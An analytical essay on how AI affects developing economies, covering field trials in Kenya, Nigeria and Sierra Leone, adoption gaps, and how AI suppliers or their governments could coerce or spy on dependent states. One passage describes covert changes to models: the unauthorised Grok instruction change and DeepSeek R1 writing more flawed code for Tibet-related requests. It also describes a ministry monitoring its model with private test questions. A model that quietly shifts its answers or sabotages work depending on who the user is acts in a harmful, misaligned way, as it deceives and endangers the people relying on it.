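Suppose a country has a national income of $100 billion, including $8 billion from exporting call-centre and software services. Workers who produce a fifth of the national income start using AI and become 10% more productive, which adds $2 billion. Two million of them pay $200 a year each for a foreign model, or $0.4 billion in total, which leaves a net gain of $1.6 billion. The country breaks even if foreign customers withdraw 20% of their business. It comes out $0.4 billion ahead if they withdraw 15%, and $0.4 billion behind if they withdraw 25%.

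| Invented country, $ billion a year | 15% of service exports lost | 25% lost | 15% lost, no access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain (G) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Payments abroad (P) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Lost export earnings (L) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Net effect (N) | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

A country without access to AI does worst, because its export losses depend on its customers' access rather than its own. If the British bank can automate its calls, Manila loses the work whether or not anyone there may use the same model. Refusing foreign AI therefore does not protect exports. Considering income alone, a country should use foreign AI whenever G is larger than P, regardless of L.

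The example assumes that displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If they replace half of the lost value in new jobs, L halves and the country can lose 40% of its service exports before it is worse off. Harari's premise that poor countries cannot afford retraining implies that displaced workers would replace very little of that value. Whether the country gains or loses therefore depends on its labour market as well as on the technology.

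The sum also mixes currencies. Payments abroad and lost exports are mostly in dollars, while much of the productivity gain consists of things like faster paperwork and better lessons, which earn no foreign currency. Even in the favourable case, the invented country has $1.6 billion less foreign currency each year to pay for fuel, medicines and debt, unless AI also helps it export something else.

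### Outsourcing in India and the Philippines

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) provides good evidence on call centres. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that kept its agents and introduced a tool based on GPT-3 to suggest replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained most.

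If the number of problems stays the same, the employer then needs 13% fewer agents (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). All the jobs survive only if cheaper support leads clients to send 15% more work. A system that answers by itself, rather than helping people to answer as this tool did, could remove far more jobs.

Neither India's technology industry nor the Philippines' outsourcing industry was shrinking before 2026. Nasscom estimated that the Indian industry added 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, bringing the total to 5.8 million. The Philippine outsourcing association counted about 1.8 million workers in 2024, more than the year before. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, did announce in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its workforce, but its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI.

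These totals are evidence against the view that chatbots would quickly wipe out outsourcing. They are not enough to predict the effect of the much stronger models of 2026, and a total can keep rising even when companies stop hiring beginners.

Indian programmers readily use the AI tools that threaten their work. India accounted for 5.8% of use of Claude's consumer service in November 2025, second only to the United States, though this is low for a country with nearly 18% of the world's people. In Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report, coding made up more than half of Indian use, compared with about a third worldwide. Using these tools could help Indian companies keep their clients by charging less, but it also increases India's payments abroad.

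### A business adviser on WhatsApp

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether cheap AI advice raises the income of small firms in Kenya. From May 2023 they recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. About half, chosen at random, received free access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which usually gave three to five suggestions per question. The others received a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. The firms ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Over the next two months, 97% of the owners completed all four follow-up surveys.

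On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses were already doing badly, and may have made them over 15% better for owners of stronger businesses.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. Owners of weak businesses tended to choose generic suggestions, such as lower prices and more advertising, which cost money and do not always bring customers. Owners of strong businesses found ideas that suited their businesses, such as backup power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

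This is the reverse of the call-centre result, where the least experienced workers gained most. Otis and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A support agent sees a suggested reply to a narrow problem, whereas each owner received about two dozen suggestions on every aspect of a business and had to judge which were good. AI advice may therefore be least useful to people who lack the expertise to assess it. The gain for stronger firms is less certain than the loss for weaker ones, and two months is a short time for a business. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a newer model might prompt the owner for details about the business before recommending a discount.

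### Tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Students aged about 15 volunteered, and a lottery decided who could attend twelve 90-minute after-school English sessions. They worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, a free chatbot then running on GPT-4. Teachers kept students on task and gave them an opening prompt designed to make the chatbot tutor them rather than give them answers.

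The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The gain was 0.24 in English alone and 0.21 on the school's own end-of-term exam. De Simone and colleagues equate the result with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a comparison that reflects how little students usually learn in a year as much as the chatbot's effect.

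One reason for caution is that only 759 of the 1,328 randomised students took the final test (64% of the winners and 50% of the others). The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for the missing students, but fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. More fundamentally, the winners received up to 18 hours of supervised English practice with a chatbot while the others received no extra lessons, so we cannot tell from the trial how much a teacher or a good workbook would have achieved in the same time.

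A later trial with newer models has a better comparison because the chatbot replaced ordinary teaching instead of adding to it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their normal lessons, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro and switching to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, though the plausible range runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write the tests. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials, 1,637 students took the final test, a far higher share than in Benin City.

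Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. For each standard deviation a student started above the average, the benefit grew by 0.195. If the relationship is linear, a student who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who began one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. In Nigeria, too, students with better marks and from better-off homes gained more. Google and Fab AI admit that this is the opposite of what they want, and they don't expect more capable models to correct it unless classes change how they use them.

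### Second opinions in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult, a GPT-4o-based tool built into the patient records of Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. As a clinical officer typed notes, the tool checked them, with the patient's name removed, and raised an alert if the diagnosis or treatment looked wrong. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients.

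Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool.

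The effect may have been small partly because clinicians often disregarded the tool. A panel examined 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, followed part of it in 57% and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. As in the Kenyan businesses, the results depended heavily on how people used the advice.

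A trial of this size could also miss rare but important successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool prompted Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, to listen again to a baby's chest. Njeri heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The trial's researchers calculated that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda regularly audits its clinicians, so a rural clinic with weaker care might gain more from the tool, if it had the computers.

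The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with the tool. That saving alone was more than the payment for the model, though not necessarily more than the full cost of running the system. For uses like this, the payments abroad that count toward the net effect are very small.

| Trial | Model | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan businesses, 2023 (Otis and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 640 owners | no clear average effect |
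| Nigerian schools, 2024 (De Simone and colleagues) | GPT-4, through Copilot | 1,328 students, 759 tested | +0.31 standard deviations |
| Kenyan clinics, 2025 (Agweyu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 9,691 patients | no clear effect on treatment failure |
| Sierra Leonean schools, 2025 (Google and Fab AI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | 1,763 students | +0.26 standard deviations |

All four trials used foreign models through ordinary remote access, so a country did not have to build or host anything to get these benefits. None of them compared a weaker model with a stronger one, so they do not measure how much a country loses by being a year or two behind the frontier. That loss is probably small for a school English lesson and larger for designing a drug or defending a bank's network.

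### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The estimates are based on anonymised data from Microsoft's own products. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports Microsoft's second-quarter figures as 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

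The gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, so Microsoft is right that it is widening in absolute terms. The ratio hardly changed, with use in the North about 1.8 times that in the South in both quarters. If the averages are weighted by population, the world figure of 18.8% implies that about two thirds of the people who use AI live in the Global South.

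AI use is not highest in the countries that build frontier models. The United States ranks only 21st in AI use, at 33%. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that reported the same data, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Thailand is at 13.4%. People in a country can evidently use AI widely without a frontier developer of their own, though national wealth helps.

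Anthropic (2026) used Claude conversations from November 2025 to compare countries' use with their income, and found that 1% more income per person goes with 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use per person (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2). Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, which include most emerging economies. If so, low income alone does not explain their low use, and policy may have more room to change it. Both analyses cover one company's product, and users who disguise their location distort the figures for small countries. Anthropic also found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away (*India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But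 Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

Claude is also used more for coursework in the poorest countries than elsewhere, while personal use is highest in rich ones. Users in countries with low Claude use are more likely to hand over a whole task instead of working through it with the model, even after Anthropic adjusted for the kinds of task involved. Handing over a task may save more time, but the user probably learns less from it.

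User counts don't show how much AI each user has access to. A student who asks one question in three months counts the same as a company that runs a hundred AI agents day and night. Irwin and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for gaps in whether people have such agents, how good they are and how many they can run. Price contributes to these gaps. OpenAI launched its top individual ChatGPT plan at $200 a month, while owners at the 95th percentile of the Kenyan sample made about $340 a month in profit.

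### Electricity, language and skills

Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, including electricity and an internet connection, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. No model helps them directly, however good or freely available it is. The Nigerian trial chose only schools with computer laboratories, and even these had frequent power cuts and lost connections. Its results therefore come from schools that already had the basics.

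Language limits AI use even among people who are online. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria using 2023 data, records failures with local translation, accents, places and markets. Newer models handle more languages, and Microsoft attributes part of Japan's recent growth in use to better Japanese abilities. But Japan is a rich market with abundant text, which gave developers good reason to improve their models' Japanese. They have less reason to improve Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, so its speakers may get much weaker abilities from the same model than English speakers do.

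Language also affects the price. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the same sentence breaks into more tokens in some languages than in others. In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the number of tokens could differ by up to 15 times. A company in Addis Ababa can pay several times more than one in London for the same answer, although newer systems have probably narrowed the difference.

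Skills and management also matter. Many Nigerian students had trouble creating accounts, and some from poorer homes had rarely used a computer. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that weak reading held their students back. The Kenyan owners had no such difficulties, but the weaker ones still lost money.

For most everyday uses, these obstacles seem to matter more than a lack of models, since OpenAI serves every African member of the United Nations. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reaches a similar conclusion and adds weak data and institutions to the obstacles. It recommends that developing economies adapt "small AI", meaning cheap models for particular tasks in local languages, rather than build frontier models. The field experiments suggest that a country can benefit without building a frontier model, but they all used large, general-purpose foreign models, so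 they do not show that small ones would work as well.

### Projections of divergence

In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled a world economy in which countries differ in how much of their work AI can affect, how well prepared they are to use it, and what access they have to data and technology. They projected that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but not close it, partly because AI can do less for economies where many people are farmers or street traders. The IMF had earlier estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries.

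*The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, warns that without better policy, AI could reverse decades of narrowing gaps between countries, because they start with such different infrastructure, skills and institutions. It also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth. Gaps could still widen if Singapore took much of that gain and Afghanistan very little. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that benefits "may concentrate in already-rich regions".

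Emerging economies can keep catching up with rich countries even if they gain less from AI. As a group, they have recently grown about two percentage points a year faster. Suppose AI adds one point a year to growth in rich countries and half a point in emerging economies, a ratio that fits the IMF's projection. Emerging economies would still grow 1.5 points a year faster. To reverse the catch-up, AI would have to raise annual growth in rich countries by over two points more than in emerging economies. At the same two-to-one ratio, it would have to add more than four points to rich countries' growth, which would need far more automation than the uses tested in these trials.

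## How a supplier of AI could put pressure on a dependent state

The Kenyan clinics paid only four cents a patient for a foreign model, but that price does not include what the supplier or its government might demand once a health service can no longer work without the model.

Political scientists call the power to make such demands "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which someone can exploit their position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

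### Cutting off and watching

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace this power to how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to the best-connected participants, so a few participants become hubs that everyone else needs. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Banks joined because it was faster and safer than telex, and no one designed it as a tool of coercion.

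A state with authority over a hub can limit or penalise other people's use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

Harari's scenario of a remote shutdown is an example of a chokepoint. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt, as quoted by Brussels Signal, that conquerors once had to send soldiers, whereas the new colonialists "only have to cut the data link". His other scenario, in which foreigners hold files on a country's politicians, is an example of a panopticon.

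Farrell and Newman add, as Harari does not, that the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give it orders. In 2019 they concluded that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off another state. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models suggests that this limit no longer protects users of AI, unless the courts restore it.

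The theory does not apply to ordinary commodities such as wheat, which a buyer can get from many sellers. Whether it applies to capable AI models therefore depends largely on whether buyers can easily switch suppliers, as they can with wheat, or have few alternatives, as with SWIFT.

### When a threat to cut a country off works

Cutting a country off harms it, but coercion also requires the country to do something it would otherwise refuse. As a rough rule, a government that weighs only costs will give in if

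p × (cT + R) > D

where c is the damage per day without the service, T is the number of days until a replacement works, R is the price of the replacement, and D is the cost of doing what the supplier wants. The remaining term, p, is the government's estimate of the chance that the supplier will carry out the threat.

Suppose a supplier's government threatens to shut off a country's customs system unless it gets a concession worth $500 million. The country would lose $20 million for each day without the system, a replacement costs $50 million, and the country thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is real. If it can replace the system in 10 days, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × ($200 million + $50 million) = $125 million, so it should refuse. If replacement takes 100 days, the expected loss is 0.5 × ($2,000 million + $50 million) = $1,025 million, so it should give in. The expected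 loss exceeds the value of the concession once replacement takes about 48 days.

Coercion therefore requires four conditions. There must be few alternative suppliers, which makes T long, and replacement must be costly. The supplier must be able to single out the target, because a threat that would also harm its customers at home is hard to believe. It must also be willing to bear its own losses. The rule leaves out the fear that one concession will invite further demands, so some governments will refuse even when conceding is the better choice under the rule.

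### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, an Indian company part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including staff Outlook and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)).

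Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services just before the court was to hear the case, and Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that both companies confirmed this. Nayara credited the court's "prompt intervention", according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Because Microsoft restored them before the hearing, the case does not show whether an Indian judge could have forced it to.

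The harm seems to have been limited. Nayara cut back its refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara quickly found another email provider, the Indian firm Rediff (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*), but switching providers could not replace the data in its Microsoft accounts.

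The suspension of Nayara's service shows that a company important to a country's fuel supply can lose a digital service without any decision by the supplier's own government. The sanctions were European, and Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. This was not coercion, because nobody demanded anything of India.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Nobody disputes that he lost the account, but there is disagreement about who disconnected him.

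Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further, telling a British parliamentary hearing that the decision was the court's, not Microsoft's (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). The company later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises a story in The Register. Microsoft still maintains that the court decides which of its users have access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, another summary of the same story.

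Who closed Khan's account may matter little if Microsoft told the court that this one account put the whole contract at risk. Under the sanctions, an American company that provides technological services to Khan risks criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven officials of the International Criminal Court in an apparent attempt to stop its Palestine and Afghanistan investigations. The prosecutor's office slowed down for some months, but the investigations continued, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the website Justice Info. But Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that sanctions on the whole court "will bring things to a halt", because American companies supply the systems in which it stores and analyses evidence.

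Reuters reported in September 2025 that Trump was considering such sanctions. Since the first sanctions, the court has backed up evidence and begun replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source German alternative. Under the rule above, a threat that nobody carries out gives the target time to reduce T.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, ordered a cut in coverage from the company's Starlink satellite internet service during Ukraine's counteroffensive in September 2022. Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* says the account rests on three unnamed people and places the shutdown near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian ones. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine. Surveillance drones lost their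 connection and long-range artillery lost its means of aiming (Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025)). SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. If it is right, one businessman disrupted an army's operation, which is alarming but differs from what Harari describes because Musk asked for nothing in return.

The second episode, if it happened, would come much closer to a supplier putting pressure on a dependent state. In February 2025, Reuters reported, citing three sources, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it for access to its minerals (Otago Daily Times, *Ukraine access to vital Starlink threat*). One source said the Americans told Ukraine that the shutoff was imminent unless it made a deal. Musk called the report false but offered no evidence, according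 to Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*.

Ukraine had no equal replacement for Starlink. The French company Eutelsat had about 600 satellites in low orbit, compared with Starlink's 7,000 (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telecoms company Eutelsat in talks with EU to provide satellite internet* (2025)). Ukraine signed a minerals agreement in April 2025, on better terms than Washington first proposed. But the United States had suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing in March, so nobody can tell how much a threat to cut off Starlink contributed.

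In the third episode, Russian troops lost service. The Carnegie Endowment describes how they had acquired terminals through third countries and registered them to front men. By late 2025 they were attaching the terminals to attack drones. SpaceX could not cut off service along the whole front line, because Ukrainian units used it there too. Ukraine therefore drew up a "white list" of its own terminals, and in early February 2026 SpaceX disconnected all the others (The Washington Times (2026)).

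The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) found early signs of fewer Russian assaults and of some retreats east of Zaporizhzhia. However, according to a Ukrainian adviser cited by the Polish research institute OSW (2026), Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own satellite terminals to the front by 9 February. The deliveries alone do not establish how well these terminals worked.

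The white list blocked any terminal that was not on it, so SpaceX only had to recognise the Ukrainian terminals to cut off the Russian ones. An AI company that verified its customers' identities could exclude one country in the same way.

| Case | Quick replacement? | Only the target affected? | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara, 2025 | for email, not for stored data | yes | none | service back within two weeks |
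| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | for one mailbox | yes | implied: drop certain investigations | investigations continued |
| Starlink near Beryslav, 2022 (disputed) | no | probably not | none known | Ukrainian units lost contact |
| Starlink and minerals, 2025 (disputed) | no | no cut-off took place | a minerals deal | deal signed, under other pressure too |
| Russian Starlink users, 2026 | partly, within days | yes | none | fewer Russian attacks reported |

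Coercion did not clearly succeed in any of these five cases, and three involved no known demand. These cases may understate the risk, because a government that gives in to a private threat has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### What a hub can learn

The best-documented case of a supplier spying on its customers involves machines that the buyers kept in their own offices. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines, which scramble messages, to more than 120 governments, including those of India, Pakistan, Iran and several Latin American dictatorships. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, based on an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged the machines so they could easily decode the messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until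 2018.

According to these reports, American eavesdroppers read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David peace talks and passed Argentina's military messages to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War. Farrell and Newman predict these kinds of bargaining and military advantages. Egypt negotiated at a disadvantage but remained independent, so its case falls well short of Harari's scenario, in which the holder of the files controls a country's leaders.

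A state that exploits secrets also risks revealing how it got them. After President Reagan spoke publicly in 1986 about intercepted Libyan messages, suspicion of Crypto AG's machines grew. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen and held him for nine months.

Evidence about the African Union is much weaker. China paid for and built the organisation's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported, citing anonymous sources, that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China called the story absurd, and the head of the African Union's commission also rejected it. The organisation kept working with Huawei, which had supplied much of the equipment. In 2020 Reuters reported on an internal memo about a separate incident in which suspected Chinese hackers had copied footage from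 the building's security cameras. The memo makes Chinese spying on the headquarters more plausible, but does not confirm the nightly transfers.

A more open method is for the United States to order companies to hand over information they hold. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) described subpoenas to ten technology companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, for their communications with European regulators. In May 2026 the Dutch magazine Vrij Nederland reported that Microsoft had given Congress emails, minutes and the names of Dutch civil servants who enforce EU rules for online platforms (NL Times' *Microsoft accused of leaking Dutch civil servants' names to U.S. government* (2026)). The subpoenas cover the companies' dealings with officials, not the files their customers store with them. But a Microsoft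 executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

A hub's power to cut users off conflicts with its power to collect information from them. If Washington cuts a ministry off from an American model, it also loses whatever it could have learned from the ministry's requests. A government that values this information therefore has a reason to leave the service running.

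### American packages and Chinese offers

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, systems for managing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health and farming. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and feasibility studies. One stated aim of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

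Such a package could give a country a local data centre that it could not otherwise finance, but it could also make every condition for coercion easier to meet. If one group supplies the model, the security tools and the applications, replacing the model may mean replacing the rest. The packages must also comply with American export controls, so the Commerce Department can still restrict later deliveries. A buyer can reduce the risk by requiring each layer to work with other suppliers' products, though a country that needs the loan may lack the bargaining power to do so.

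China's offers are less of a single package. Huawei sells data-centre equipment and cloud services, while DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of powerful models. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on Huawei's cloud still depends on a Chinese company. Huawei makes few AI chips, which limits how much hardware China can offer. In July 2025 the Chinese government also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and promised to help developing countries build AI capacity.

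When two suppliers compete, each can make its offer conditional on the buyer rejecting the other, which limits the buyer's choice. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's chips could violate American export controls. The following week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using those chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

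### Why a supplier might hold back

The usual reassurance is that suppliers won't cut customers off for fear of losing others. Milward told the British committee that if Microsoft willingly cut customers off, "we would not have a business for very long". He also cited Microsoft's contractual promises to defend government customers in American courts and a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, replied that the US government has "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

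Maynard's point seems right. The company's interest in its reputation makes it reluctant to take part, but does not affect what a government would order, and an order like the June directive takes effect long before a court can rule. The size of the customer also matters, because losing India would noticeably reduce AI companies' revenue, while losing Malawi would barely affect it.

Competition among suppliers helps a dependent state when one company decides on its own to cut off service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). By then the unit had apparently moved its data, and it reportedly planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.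 But the unit could not have turned to Amazon if the US government had ordered both companies to stop serving it.

Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that Washington orders American companies to cut a country off, and an independent 5% chance that Beijing orders Chinese companies to do the same. A country with two American suppliers has a 5% chance of losing both. With one American and one Chinese supplier, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. However, two foreign governments may then be watching the country instead of one.

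Some emerging economies could also retaliate. The Democratic Republic of the Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled that year. China obtained a truce in its trade dispute with the United States after threatening broad controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. But China's strength comes from refining these metals as well as mining them, whereas most of Congo's cobalt goes to Chinese refineries, so a Congolese ban would hurt China before the United States. Mineral bans also take effect slowly because buyers hold months of stock, while a company can end remote access to AI in minutes. A large market is a better defence, but few countries in the Global South have one.

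### AI in ministries, banks and armies

Suppliers can suddenly shut down any cloud service, as happened with Nayara's email, and this includes remote AI. An installed copy of an old word processor, by contrast, keeps working after its maker stops supporting it. AI differs from other cloud services more in how hard it is to replace, what it reveals to its supplier and how easily the supplier can change it.

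For simple tasks, AI may be easier to replace than other software. A ministry that uses a model to summarise letters can send the same text to a rival model by changing a few lines of code. Replacing the model becomes much harder once an agent has access to dozens of databases and staff have adapted their work to how it behaves, because a different model will make different mistakes and someone has to test the system again. If the ministry has also dismissed the clerks who used to do the work, it cannot go back to doing it on paper.

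How long users can wait for a replacement also varies. An office that issues building permits could wait a week. A bank that uses AI to screen payments for fraud may have only hours before it must stop payments or let them through unchecked. The Ukrainian artillery near Beryslav needed its connection at once.

Officials' requests to an AI model may also give its supplier better intelligence than their emails would. Officials email colleagues about decisions they have made, but they may ask a model about options they are still considering and attach the confidential documents needed for an answer. A supplier that kept these requests would have something closer to the files Harari describes than to what Crypto AG's customers provided.

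Changing a model's answers is a third power, which Farrell and Newman's scheme does not include. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that updates can gradually shift a model's behaviour away from what its users intended. A supplier could also do this on purpose. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

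Users noticed that change within hours because it was so crude, but a subtler one could go unnoticed for much longer. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of tests, and in 27% when the request said the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. This shows that the quality of a model's work can depend on whom the work is for, even when the user runs a downloaded copy. It is not evidence of sabotage, and CrowdStrike thought the difference was probably an accidental result of training.

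In *You cannot download a data centre*, Sadki (2026), who advises on training for health workers, defines sovereignty over AI as the ability to choose, to leave and to judge. Only the ability to judge helps against a supplier that alters its model's answers. A health ministry could keep a private set of medical questions with known answers and test its model on them every week. The ministry would notice a general decline in accuracy, but it could easily miss a change that affected only a few rare questions.

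## Whether early control of AI could give an elite lasting power

A supplier that cuts off a ministry has power over it only until the ministry finds a replacement. But some writers fear that whoever first controls very advanced AI could gain a permanent advantage. If they are right, data colonies could not win the kind of independence that ended the European empires.

The elite could be a government, most plausibly the American or Chinese one, or the heads of an AI company. It could also be the rulers of a poorer country who buy AI from abroad. These rulers might be very secure at home but still depend on a foreign supplier.

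### Gaps that close and leads that last

In 1800, income per person in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali. Today it is about 25 times Mali's, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). But even very large gaps can close. South Korea was poor in 1960 and now has about the same income per person as Japan. Here, an advantage counts as permanent only if its holders can use it to stop others from copying, outvoting, overthrowing or outgrowing them.

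Rafael Latham-Proença, who wrote the essay, models how AI could widen the gap. In *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), he assumes that AI raises annual growth in the leading economies and that poorer economies get the same boost D years later. If the boost is a constant b, the delay eventually makes poorer countries' incomes lower by a factor of

e^(b × D)

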